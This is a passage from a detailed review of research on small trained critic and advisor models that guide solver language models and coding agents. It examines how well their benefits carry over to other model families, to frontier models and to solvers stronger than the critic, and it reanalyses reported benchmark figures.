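Utility is also a loose measure because it records how often GPT-4 prefers the revision, not how often a wrong answer becomes right. The trained critics also raised accuracy on benchmarks with checkable answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 17.1% of first answers were right. After revision, 25.4% were right with the untrained LLaMA-3-8B critic and 32.3% with the trained one. But these figures pool all five solvers. LLaMA-3-8B is probably better at mathematics than the LLaMA-2 solvers it advised, so it could have raised their scores partly by supplying solutions.

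The preference-trained critics, whose reward ignores revisions, helped every solver less than the critics with a revision-based reward did. They added 3.7 points for LLaMA-3-70B and an average of 2.4 for the training solvers. This comparison is useful for judging whether a revision-based reward makes a critic narrow, because a reward that ignores revisions cannot favour advice that suits one solver's way of revising, and so might be expected to produce more general critiques.

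A human evaluation of 200 responses suggests why. Annotators preferred the revision-trained critic's critiques to the preference-trained critic's by only 38% to 29.5%, with the rest ties. The margin widened to 47.5% to 27% when they compared the revisions that LLaMA-2-7B made from those critiques. Yu and colleagues found the preference-trained critiques thorough but often vague about what to change. A judge that only reads critiques may reward thorough analysis, while a reward based on revisions favours advice that a solver can act on. At least among LLaMA models, the ability to give such advice seems to transfer from one solver to another.

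### Rewarding correct verdicts as well

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that, in mathematics, rewarding a critic based only on the solver's revised answers works poorly. They first gave a 3-billion-parameter critic a reward of 1 for every right revision. The solver then broke fewer right answers but hardly fixed more wrong ones, because the critic had learned to recommend leaving answers alone. When they instead gave 1 for fixing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for preserving a right one, the critic pushed for changes, and the solver fixed more answers but went on breaking right ones. With each reward, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other. Biases like these could transfer badly, since a critic that pushes for changes does most damage to a solver that is usually right.

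Xi and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. In the first, the critic earned a reward only for a correct verdict on the first answer. In the second, its reward was

$$R(y)+\beta_1\,\mathbb{1}[\text{verdict correct}]$$

with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, used a similar sum:

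$$\mathbb{1}[\text{verdict correct}]+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}R(y_i)$$

Here the revision term counts only when the critic correctly judges the first answer wrong. The critic trained for 600 steps with λ = 0, which rewarded only its verdicts, and then for 300 steps with λ = 1 and eight revisions per critique. A reward for verdicts alone still depends on which mistakes the solver makes, but not on how the solver carries out advice. In principle, this removes one of the two ways a critic can come to depend on its training solver.

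Tang and colleagues built one critic on Qwen2.5-14B and used the same model as the solver. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the solver's score rose from 14.4% to 21.2% after one revision. Most of that gain did not depend on the revision reward, since a critic rewarded only for its verdicts throughout training brought the solver to 19.6%. But accurate verdicts alone were not enough. Imitation training had already raised the critic's verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6%, while the solver's score rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. During reinforcement learning, the critiques grew from about 500 tokens to about 3,500, which probably gave the solver more information to use.

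Tang and colleagues did not test whether their critic helps an unseen solver revise. They paired a second critic, built on a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, with three stronger solvers, but used only its verdicts. Each solver answered every AIME problem many times, the critic threw out the answers it judged wrong, and the most common remaining answer became the final answer. With 32 answers per problem, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 1.5 points higher than with a plain majority vote and 1.1 points higher than when QwQ-32B's own verdicts were used to filter. The paper's table of programming and science results seems to pair each critic with the solver used to train the other critic. The text credits the same numbers to the matching critics, so the labels are probably swapped.

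Xi and colleagues tested revision with other solvers by pairing a 7-billion-parameter critic with Qwen2.5-72B and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model the same size as the critic. They do not explicitly say that the critic trained only with Qwen2.5-7B, but they cite these results as evidence that a trained critic can be applied to other, stronger solvers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Imitation is the starting point for the reinforcement learning, and "revision reward only" is Xie and colleagues' method applied to mathematics.

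| Test and solver | First answers | Imitation only | Revision reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Qwen2.5-7B (training solver) | 45.74 | 51.84 | 53.86 | 58.40 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B | 79.14 | 79.20 | 79.40 | 80.34 |
| MATH-500, R1-Distill-7B | 84.60 | 85.60 | 85.80 | 86.60 |
| TheoremQA, Qwen2.5-7B (training solver) | 19.4 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 21.4 |
| TheoremQA, Qwen2.5-72B | 21.38 | 21.63 | 21.50 | 23.50 |
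| TheoremQA, R1-Distill-7B | 21.63 | 29.75 | 29.00 | 30.38 |

On the MATH problems, reinforcement learning with both rewards added 6.56 points over imitation for the training solver. It added 1.14 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 1.00 for R1-Distill-7B, or about five or six problems out of 500. These gains are 17% and 15% of the training solver's gain. The percentages rise to 40% and 51% if each gain is measured as the share of remaining errors removed, because the stronger solvers had fewer errors left. With the revision reward alone, Qwen2.5-72B gained only 0.20 points. The training solver may also have had an advantage unrelated to the critic, since Xi and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 12,000 example revisions to make it follow critiques.

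TheoremQA, a set of questions that require math and science theorems, provides less evidence about stronger solvers. Qwen2.5-72B started only two points above the 7-billion-parameter training solver there. R1-Distill-7B improved from 21.63% to 29.75% with the imitation-trained critic, but the critic probably contributed little to that gain. Its verdicts were right only 24.38% of the time, and calling every answer correct would have been right almost as often. A second attempt without a critique might have produced much the same gain, but the comparison does not include one.

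The critic's verdicts carried over much better than its advice. On Qwen2.5-72B's answers to MATH-500, the imitation-trained critic's verdicts were right 80.2% of the time, barely better than approving everything. The critic trained with both rewards was right 89.2% of the time, compared with 85.2% on the training solver's answers to MATH. About 20.9% of Qwen2.5-72B's answers were wrong, and 10.8% of this critic's verdicts were wrong. Even if every wrong verdict was a missed error, the critic caught nearly half of the solver's wrong answers. Yet revision raised the solver's score by only 1.2 points, so the critic's advice did not lead Qwen2.5-72B to a right answer for most of the errors it caught.

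## Do trained critics and advisors carry over to frontier models and to agents of other families?

Most of the solvers in the revision experiments were open models, and the strongest commercial one, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Later studies tested advice from trained models on newer commercial models and on agents that work for dozens of steps before submitting anything. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to help cheap commercial solvers such as GPT-4o mini, then paired them with GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They call the small models advisors because some of them give guidance before the solver attempts anything.

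### Advice before an attempt and advice after one

In the two-step version, the advisor reads the task and writes advice, and the solver then answers with the advice in view:

$$c\sim Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\qquad y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,c)$$

In the three-step version, the solver answers, the advisor comments on the answer, and the solver revises it. Only this version is critique, because a two-step advisor never reads its training solver's mistakes. The reward can still teach a two-step advisor which warnings that solver needs and how to word them.

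Asawa and colleagues used the three-step version only for tax problems, where the advisor learned better with it than with the two-step version. For coding, they used a third arrangement, in which the advisor gives advice at the start and again after every five steps the solver takes. They trained all the advisors with GRPO, using a reward based on the solver's final result.

They trained with cheap solvers because training requires so many solver calls. With 200 training examples, 20 passes through them and 8 pieces of advice per example, it takes 200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 calls. They estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, which was more than they could afford. A cheap solver cuts the cost by orders of magnitude. Averaging the reward over several solver runs for each piece of advice would make the reward less noisy, but they found the extra calls too expensive.

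### From cheap solvers to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro

The tax problems require calculating a person's refund or liability from a financial profile and the filing instructions. The translation task is to translate Kalamang, a language with very little written material, into English, and the score measures how much of the wording overlaps with a reference translation. The coding task is to resolve reported issues in one Python library in fewer steps.

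| Task | Training solver | Alone | With trained advisor | Frontier solver | Alone | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, share correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 76.8% | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Kalamang, overlap score | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Coding, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |

With the advisor's help, GPT-5.2 gained 18.4 points on the tax problems, and GPT-4.1 mini, the solver used in training, gained 12.0. Without advice, GPT-5.2 scored barely higher than GPT-4.1 mini, so the advisor was not helping a solver that was much better at the task. GPT-5.2 did make better use of the advice, which removed 56% of its errors compared with 34% of GPT-4.1 mini's. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that larger solvers follow critiques more fully.

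The tax result is also the least reliable of the three. The test set has only 25 problems, so a gain of 18.4 points amounts to fewer than five problems. Some of the gain may come from GPT-5.2 having a second attempt, because the baseline is its first answer. An untrained advisor lowered the score of GPT-4.1 mini, the solver used in training, from 64.8% to 52.0%. Compared with that 52.0%, training the advisor added 24.8 points. For GPT-5.2, Asawa and colleagues discuss only the comparison with the solver alone, so we can't tell how much of the 24.8 points carried over.

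The Kalamang gain shrank from 12.7 points with GPT-4o mini to 1.6 with GPT-5, though it was still statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03). Asawa and colleagues attribute this partly to limited headroom, since an expert human scores 51.6 and GPT-5 scores close to that without the advisor. Headroom can't be the whole reason, because the advisor closed 69% of the gap between GPT-4o mini and the human expert but only 30% of GPT-5's much smaller gap. They also attribute it to GPT-5 already having most of the knowledge the advisor supplied, which seems more important.

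In the coding experiment, Gemini 3 Pro's average number of steps fell from 31.7 to 26.3, a 17.0% reduction. The paper's abstract gives 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that is the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the training solver, whose average fell from 19.1 to 14.4. In absolute terms, Gemini 3 Pro saved slightly more steps (5.4 compared with 4.7), and its success rate did not fall.

However, the advisor could already save steps before it was trained. An untrained advisor prompted to care about efficiency brought Gemini 2.5 Flash down to 13.7 steps, but the share of issues Flash resolved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training brought the share back to 61.2% and added 0.7 steps. A useful test for Gemini 3 Pro would therefore check whether an untrained advisor makes it resolve fewer issues. If it doesn't, the trained advisor's 17% may have little to do with training.

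### Solvers from other companies

GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each come from the same company as the solver their advisor trained with. In an appendix, Asawa and colleagues tested advisors with solvers from other companies. The coding advisor, trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced GPT-5's average from 8.1 steps to 7.1 (p ≈ 0.02) and left its success rate about the same. The Kalamang advisor, trained with GPT-4o mini, raised Claude 4.5 Haiku's score from 40.2 to 45.1. It also helped a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which the researchers added because it had probably seen more Chinese and less English in training than GPT-4o mini.

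On Kalamang translation, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 scored 33.1, 40.2 and 46.2 alone, a spread of 13.1 points. With the advisor they scored 45.8, 45.1 and 47.8, a spread of 2.7. If the advice had helped each solver translate better in its own way, the stronger ones should have stayed well ahead. The narrower spread suggests that the advice, which could take any form, already contained much of the translation, and that the solvers copied or lightly edited it. Counting how many words of the advice appear in the translations would test this inference.

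### Telling the solver something it can't know

In three further experiments, the solver had to satisfy preferences that nobody had stated. Invented users wanted reviews of a certain length or reading level, and invented students wanted worked mathematics solutions in a certain style. The advisor had to discover these preferences from the rewards alone. For length, the reward was

$$\frac{1}{1+|L-L^*|/L^*}$$

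where L is the length of the review and L* is the length the user wants.

With GPT-4o mini, the training solver, the advisors scored 0.94 out of 1 for length, 99.6% for reading level and 0.948 for mathematics solutions, all close to perfect. With GPT-5 they raised the reward from 40–60% of the maximum to at least 85%, but scores for length and mathematics solutions stayed below those with GPT-4o mini. Asawa and colleagues explain that the advisor had tailored its wording to get the desired response from GPT-4o mini. Because the effect of advice depends on how a solver carries it out, some performance was lost with GPT-5 even though it is far more capable.

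The loss is small compared with the gain that carried over. The length advisor raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's reward from 0.433 to 0.836. If every review missed its requested length by the same proportion, the error fell from about 130% of that length to about 20%. Advice of this kind probably transfers well because it states a fact that any competent solver can use, whatever its family. In one printed example, for a user who wants ten words, the trained advisor recommends eight to ten and supplies an eleven-word review of *Frankenstein* as a sample.

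Asawa and colleagues also trained an advisor for 20 passes on MATH-500, again with GPT-4o mini, and it brought no significant improvement. They conclude that an advisor helps only if it can learn something the solver does not already know. This fits their successes, which involved Kalamang vocabulary, the preferences of particular users, and the layout of one code library. But their conclusion is about advisors that supply knowledge. A critic can also help by noticing a slip in work that the solver knew how to do, and Xi and colleagues' critic did raise mathematics scores, though only slightly for stronger solvers. The transfer to GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that advisors can pass on knowledge to a frontier model, but weaker evidence that skill at finding errors carries over.

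### One critic and six coding agents

Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to critique in *Steer, Don't Solve*. A coding agent has 150 steps to fix a reported bug in a real software project. After every five or ten steps, a critic reads the history so far, checks for twelve kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and adds a sentence or two of guidance. The test set, SWE-Bench Verified, contains 500 such bugs.

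The researchers first trained small Qwen3 models as critics by having them imitate critiques that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote of attempts by two agents, CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next-80B. They then gave the 4-billion-parameter critic a round of DPO, for which it wrote ten critiques at each point and Claude Opus 4.6 picked the best and the worst based on whether the guidance was correct and clear.

Neither training stage rewards the critic for an agent's success, and the researchers kept critiques from both failed and successful attempts. Training could therefore fit the critic to the two agents' mistakes, but not to how they act on advice.

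The table gives the percentage of bugs each agent resolved with the 4-billion-parameter critic. The last column is the score after both training stages minus the score with the untrained critic.

| Coding agent | Attempts used for imitation? | No critic | Untrained critic | After imitation | After imitation and DPO | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Yes | 20.0 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 | +6.0 |
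| Qwen3-32B | No | 8.8 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 14.4 | +4.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | No | 3.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 14.8 | +8.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | No | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | +6.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | No | 20.4 | 16.8 | 31.2 | 34.8 | +18.0 |
| o3-mini | No | 19.0 | 20.4 | 27.6 | 28.2 | +7.8 |

Training the critic added 6.0 points for Qwen3-Next-80B, the agent whose attempts it learned from during imitation, and an average of 8.8 points for the other five agents. That average falls to 6.5 without GPT-OSS-120B, which gained more partly because the untrained critic had lowered its score. Gandhi and colleagues don't say which agent's attempts they used for DPO, so one of the five may have played some part in training. The scores after imitation alone avoid this problem, and the gain was again larger for the other five agents, averaging 6.2 points compared with 4.0 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

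Coming from the critic's own model family did not help an agent either. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Next-80B both belong to that family, but Qwen3-32B gained least, and the agents from OpenAI and Z.AI all gained at least as much as Qwen3-Next-80B.

A few features of the experiment make these results look better than they should. For each pair of agent and critic, the table in the paper reports the better of two results, one with critiques every five steps and one with critiques every ten. Agents without a critic had only one result. The untrained critic also had two, so the last column of the table is less affected than the gains over no critic. The significance tests compare each agent's best trained critic with no critic, and all six differences are significant (p < 0.001), but the paper has no such test against the untrained critic. For Qwen3-32B, the difference between the trained and untrained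 critics is 21 bugs out of 500.

### Getting an agent to submit at all

An agent that runs out of steps before submitting its work fails even if the work is good. On its own, GLM-4.7-Flash submitted something in only 36% of its attempts. A critic could raise such an agent's score just by telling it to finish. After step 100, Gandhi and colleagues tell the critic in its prompt how many steps remain and ask it to recommend submitting.

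| Coding agent | Submitted: no critic | Submitted: untrained critic | Submitted: trained critic | Correct when submitted: no critic | Correct when submitted: untrained critic | Correct when submitted: trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 92.6% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 21.6% | 20.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 90.0% | 69.2% | 11.8% | 11.3% | 20.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 14.9% |
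| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.0% | 70.4% | 79.2% | 60.0% | 42.3% | 45.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 21.4% | 16.8% | 35.1% |
| o3-mini | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 19.1% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

GLM-4.7-Flash scored 14.2 points higher with the trained critic than alone, entirely because it submitted more often. Its submissions were correct less often with the critic, presumably because it mostly submitted on easy bugs when working alone. The untrained critic accounted for 8.2 of the 14.2 points. Training the critic added the other 6.0, a little over half of which also came from more submissions.

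For the other five agents, the prompt to finish explains little of what training the critic added. With GPT-OSS-20B, the untrained critic had already raised the submission rate to 98.8%, so the 8.0 points that training added must come from better submissions. Qwen3-Next-80B, GPT-OSS-120B and o3-mini almost always submitted anyway. Qwen3-32B submitted less often with the trained critic than alone, but still resolved more bugs. The prompt to finish does inflate the gains over no critic for two of the six agents.

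Some of what training added is basic. Gandhi and colleagues found that only 43.4% of the untrained 8-billion-parameter critic's critiques followed the required format, compared with 85.8% after imitation. When the untrained critic reported an error, it almost always complained that the agent had not checked its work. In 19.3% of its critiques, it invented commands that had no basis in the agent's work, and it stopped doing this entirely after training. A critic that doesn't make things up will help any agent more, so this part of the gain should transfer to any solver.

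The trained critic also redirected agents in ways that went beyond enforcing good practice. In one case, an agent kept adding a method to a file with a search-and-insert command that duplicated the method each time. The critic identified both the repetition and the unsuitable tool, and told the agent to rewrite the file another way. In a similar situation on another task, the untrained critic told the agent to run a test script that did not exist, and the agent submitted a corrupted file. The trained critic also had failures. On one bug, it made much the same demand thirteen times, although the agent had stopped acting on it.

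Gandhi and colleagues restricted the critic to general guidance because agents tend to copy anything more specific. They tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, giving advice every five steps. When it could write detailed advice, more than 30% of the final code was copied from the critic in 23 of 50 tasks, compared with 1 of 50 when it gave only general guidance. The small critics sometimes broke this restriction. In one example in the paper, the trained critic names the file and line where the bug is.

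The results with these six agents show that a critic can carry over to other families, but none of the six was a frontier model when the study appeared in 2026. Without a critic, they resolved between 3% and 22% of the bugs, far below the level at which a critic risks spoiling much correct work. Gandhi and colleagues also compared critics trained on one agent's attempts with critics trained on both agents' attempts, which bears on whether variety in training helps.

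### When the solver asks for advice

An agent needs advice at a useful moment, which can differ between solvers. Asawa and colleagues tried letting the solver decide when to consult the advisor and found that frontier models rarely did. Polezhaev and colleagues let the solver decide by default, but their instructions tell it to consider consulting the critic at least once, and the solvers that consulted it usually did so only once. Even a critic that helps other solvers might be of no use to a confident one that never consults it.

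Giving a critique at a fixed step can hide some of the critic's benefit to a new solver if that step was tuned for the solver used in training. Polezhaev and colleagues gave one critique at a fixed step on questions that require several searches. Qwen3-4B answered 17.8% correctly with advice at step 3 and 30.9% with advice at step 4, and it did best with advice at step 5. Qwen3-30B, a larger model not used to train the critic, did best at step 4 and scored five points lower at step 5.

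### Solvers released in 2026

As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have tested a trained critic or advisor with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The closest evidence comes from tests with their immediate predecessors.

Polezhaev and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter critics, trained only with Qwen3-4B, on three larger solvers. The most recent are Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K3, a 2026 model from Moonshot AI. The solvers answered 200 questions by searching either 20 passages supplied with each question or all of Wikipedia. Each setting had its own critic. The table shows the percentage of questions each solver answered correctly.

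| Setting and solver | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic | Gain from training | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Qwen3-4B (training solver) | 21.6 | 23.3 | 46.9 | +23.6 | |
| Passages, Qwen3-30B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 41.6 | +6.9 | 29% |
| Passages, Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 55.9 | +10.6 | 45% |
| Passages, Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 51.0 | +16.6 | 70% |
| Wikipedia, Qwen3-4B (training solver) | 10.4 | 16.1 | 21.1 | +5.1 | |
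| Wikipedia, Qwen3-30B | 19.9 | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 | 5% |
| Wikipedia, Qwen3.8-27B | 26.7 | 23.7 | 27.5 | +3.8 | 75% |
| Wikipedia, Kimi K3 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 26.3 | +6.5 | 128% |

In both settings, training the critic helped Kimi K3 more than either of the unseen Qwen models, even though the critic and the solver it trained with are both Qwen models. The Wikipedia figures are less certain because the gains are small and each score has a standard error of two to three points. Kimi K3 started lower than Qwen3.8-27B, so it was not the stronger solver on these questions. The experiment also limited every solver to about 8,000 tokens of context, far less than a large model normally has. A critic that prompts the solver to stop searching and answer may be especially useful under such a limit.

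The critic trained on Wikipedia searches also helped Qwen3.8-27B, a solver it had not trained with, on customer-service tasks, which neither the critic nor its training solver had practised. On 40 retail tasks, the solver's success rate was 50.3% alone, 53.8% with the untrained critic and 58.1% with the trained one. On 20 airline tasks, it was 74.4% both alone and with the untrained critic, and 78.1% with the trained one. These figures are rough because there were so few tasks.

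*AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains advisors directly with newer commercial models, so it does not rely on the cost argument. The advisors, built on Qwen3-8B, guide Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in tasks that require many calls to outside tools. Before each of the solver's responses, the advisor either writes advice or stays silent. It learns from the final reward, as in GRPO, and from corrections to its own earlier advice.

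Many of those corrections are true but don't help the particular solver. For example, better advice about searching for flights doesn't help a solver that already searches reliably and only goes wrong when it guesses the passenger's identifier. Agrawal and colleagues therefore kept mainly the corrections at points where the original advice seemed to influence the solver. When they swapped the two advisors between solvers, each still beat a swapped advisor trained by GRPO alone by 3.1 points on a test of tool use, even though selecting corrections this way might be expected to tie an advisor more closely to the solver it trained with.

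The new method's advantage over GRPO shrank when advisors were paired with the other family's solver. With the solver it had trained with, the method beat GRPO by 6.4 points for Gemini and 4.2 for Claude. After the exchange, about half of that advantage remained on Gemini and about three quarters on Claude. The exchanged advisors also scored below the advisors trained for each solver.

Strong solvers seem to find bad advice about the task harder to ignore than irrelevant advice. Asawa and colleagues expect frontier models to ignore irrelevant advice, and in their tests an advisor trained to control the length of reviews did not hurt a GPT-5 model on three unrelated benchmarks. But the untrained Qwen3-8B advisor lowered the average scores of both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The untrained critic lowered Kimi K3's score on the supplied passages by about four points, similar to the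 3.6-point drop for GPT-OSS-120B in Gandhi and colleagues' test. For these solvers, part of the benefit of training is that the advice stops lowering their scores.

*RLPE* (2026) reports the clearest failure to transfer across model families. It trained an advisor to read a batch of a solver's past attempts at puzzles and write a new general prompt for that solver. The advisor's prompts raised the score of gpt-oss-20b, the solver used in training, by 16.8 points on average. They raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, a model from the same family with six times as many parameters, by 12.3 points.

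Outside that family, the benefit nearly disappeared. The average change was +1.2 points for gpt-5-nano, −1.7 for claude-haiku-4-5, −2.7 for gpt-5.4-nano and −3.4 for gemma-4-26b. The best of ten prompts did better, gaining 8.5 points for gpt-5-nano, but choosing the best prompt by its test score makes any method look good. The two gpt-oss results show that the advisor could work with a much larger solver, so solver size is unlikely to explain the poor transfer.

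The difference from the critics may come from the kind of advice. A critique points to something in the work at hand, such as a missing piece of evidence or a repeated command, and a solver from any family can check it. To write a general prompt, an advisor has to predict how a solver will behave across many puzzles, so its advice can more easily be fitted to the habits of one family. *RLPE* let its advisor read the new solver's attempts, but that was evidently not enough to correct for those habits.

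## How much weaker than the solver can a critic be?

In Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, a critic with 4 billion parameters helped a coding agent with 120 billion, but only after the critic was trained. Most experiments with deliberately weak critics have used untrained ones, so their results may understate how weak a trained critic can be and still help.

### Why a weaker model might help

Checking can be easier than solving. A reader can notice that an essay exceeds its word limit without being able to write the essay. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a weak critic only has to point the stronger solver in a useful direction, such as toward an unchecked boundary case, and the solver can do the rest even if the critic doesn't know the right answer or misses some errors.

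Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, calculate how much a solver gains, in an idealised case, from learning where its first error is. Suppose a solution has L steps with m options at each. A solver that learns only whether the whole solution is right may have to try m^L combinations, but one that learns where its first error is needs only about m × L attempts. With 5 options and 10 steps, that is nearly ten million attempts compared with 50.

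The advantage disappears if the critic must solve the problem to check an answer, or if it can tell that an answer is wrong but not how to fix it. Zhang and colleagues took questions that a 7-billion-parameter solver still got wrong in all four attempts after reinforcement learning. When they told the solver only that its answers were incorrect, it corrected itself on 7% of these questions. When they gave it step-by-step critiques, apparently from GPT-4o, it corrected itself on 55%. Because GPT-4o is stronger than this solver, the result shows that the solver often needs more than a verdict, but not that a weak critic can provide it.

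*A-PROS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. The task was to list every sum that a contiguous stretch of an array can have, and GPT-4's program missed some stretches. Llama-3.3-70B, acting as the critic, noticed the omission but recommended checking every stretch in turn. The longest arrays have about 20 billion stretches, and GPT-4's next three programs all ran out of time.

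A critic's objections also become less reliable as the solver improves. Suppose a critic objects to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the solver is right half the time, 86% of the objections are justified, but if it is right 95% of the time, only 24% are.

A weaker critic might also help because two models make different mistakes. If their failures were independent, a critic that solves only 40% of all problems would also solve 40% of the problems the solver gets wrong. In practice, some problems are hard for every model, and related models go wrong in similar ways. In *CRITICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers to mathematics problems into kinds of failure and ranked the kinds by frequency. The ranking for three small Qwen models combined had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking for Qwen2.5-72B, and the figure for Llama models was 0.88. Between the two families,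 the correlations were only 0.43 and 0.46. These correlations reflect how common each kind of failure is, not whether two models fail on the same problems. Still, a small critic from the solver's own family probably shares many of the solver's weaknesses.

Finally, a critic may know something the solver doesn't. That knowledge stops helping once the solver has it too, which is how Asawa and colleagues explain why their advisor didn't improve scores on MATH-500. An untrained small model seldom knows more than a much larger solver, so this advantage applies mainly to critics that learned something in training or can see information the solver can't, such as test results.

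### Untrained critics that can see the test results

Before training their critic, Xie and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on CodeContests, pairing each size of critic with each size of solver. The critics saw each program's test results, so they did not have to judge whether it was correct. The table shows the relative change in the number of problems solved after revision, with estimated counts in brackets.

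| Solver | 7B critic | 14B critic | 32B critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | −33% (9 to 6) | +22% (9 to 11) | −11% (9 to 8) |
| 14B | −9% (11 to 10) | −9% (11 to 10) | +9% (11 to 12) |
| 32B | 0% (10 to 10) | +30% (10 to 13) | +50% (10 to 15) |

The paper gives only percentages. They are multiples of one ninth in the first row, one eleventh in the second and one tenth in the third, which suggests that the solvers initially solved about 9, 11 and 10 problems. One problem therefore changes a result by about ten percentage points. The 7B solver did better with the 14B critic than with the 32B one, probably by chance.

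The 7B critic raised no solver's score and lowered two. In those two cases, revision broke some correct programs, even though the critic could see which ones had passed their tests. Since it didn't have to judge correctness itself, its weakness was in giving advice.

Xie and colleagues conclude that critics less capable than their solvers typically make results worse, but their figures hardly support this. Only three of the nine pairings have a critic smaller than the solver. With critique, the solver solved one fewer problem in one of these pairings, the same number in another, and three more in the third. The largest loss came when the critic and solver were the same size. A more natural reading is that a 7B model was too weak to critique these programs for any solver, while a 14B model may have been good enough to help a 32B one.

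The result for the 32B model critiquing itself rests on more data. Over five runs, its critiques based on test results raised its score from 7.88% to 11.76% without breaking any correct program. Raw test results without a critique raised it only to 8.97%. A capable critic can add a good deal to test results, but the 7B critic seems to have added nothing.

Xie and colleagues then trained only 32B critics, including the one that helped GPT-4o, so their work can't show whether training would have made a 7B critic effective.

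### Small critics that seem to help without training

Jin and colleagues report better results for untrained critics. They had Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, critique the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. They also had Qwen3-1.7B critique Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

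The table gives the percentage of problems solved. When the solver produced several answers, a problem counts as solved if any of them is right.

| Test | One answer | One answer, critiqued and revised | Two answers | Eight answers, critiqued and revised | Sixteen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.51 | 51.99 | 62.12 | 86.36 | 83.84 |
| IFEval | 61.61 | 72.11 | 67.99 | 88.05 | 77.82 |
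| AIME | 71.67 | 75.00 | 81.67 | 85.00 | 86.67 |

On AIME, the critic alone solved 24 of the 60 problems (40.00%) and the solver alone solved 43 (71.67%). After critique and revision, the solver reached 45 (75.00%). The gain is two problems, measured with one answer per problem, and each of the solver's scores has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. If the two models' failures were unrelated, the critic could have solved about seven of the 17 problems the solver initially missed.

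Critique also uses more compute, since each revised answer takes two calls to the solver and one to the critic. With two calls and no critic, the solver got 49 of the AIME problems right at least once, compared with 45 after critique. This comparison favors the solver alone, because something still has to pick the right answer from the two. A majority vote over several answers would be a fairer comparison, but Jin and colleagues did not include one. At sixteen solver calls, where both methods produce several answers to choose from, the solver alone still led slightly, with 52 problems to 51.

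The pattern differs on GPQA, where one critique helped the solver answer only about three more of the 198 questions correctly, but critique was ahead at sixteen solver calls. That lead may mean little because each question has four options. Eight random guesses would include the right option 90% of the time, so critiques could raise this score merely by making the solver change its answer more often.

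The best evidence that weak critics can help comes from IFEval, where critique raised the score for a single answer by 10.5 points and beat the solver working alone at equal numbers of solver calls. This makes sense if checking is easier than solving, since a small model can notice a missing paragraph or a forbidden word. But Jin and colleagues did not test revision without a critique or with the solver's own critique, so part of the gain could come from the solver rechecking its answer.

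Another experiment tested how much the quality of a critique matters by reusing one critique for all of a solver's answers to the same question. The best case used a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the worst case used one that had done the reverse. With sixteen answers per GPQA question, the score was 92.42% with the best critiques and 83.33% with the worst, which is slightly below the solver's score without critiques. Choosing critiques this way requires knowing the right answers, so it isn't a usable method.

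With one answer, there is only one critique to choose from, so the best, worst and random choices should all score the same apart from chance. On IFEval, however, they range from 68.29% to 73.81%. Either chance can move these scores by more than five points, or the selection used more answers than the paper describes.

### Learning from small models' failures

Jin and colleagues always took the critic from the solver's own model family, where shared blind spots are a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues made use of the similarity between related models. If small models fail in the same ways as larger models in their family, their mistakes can be used to warn the larger model in advance.

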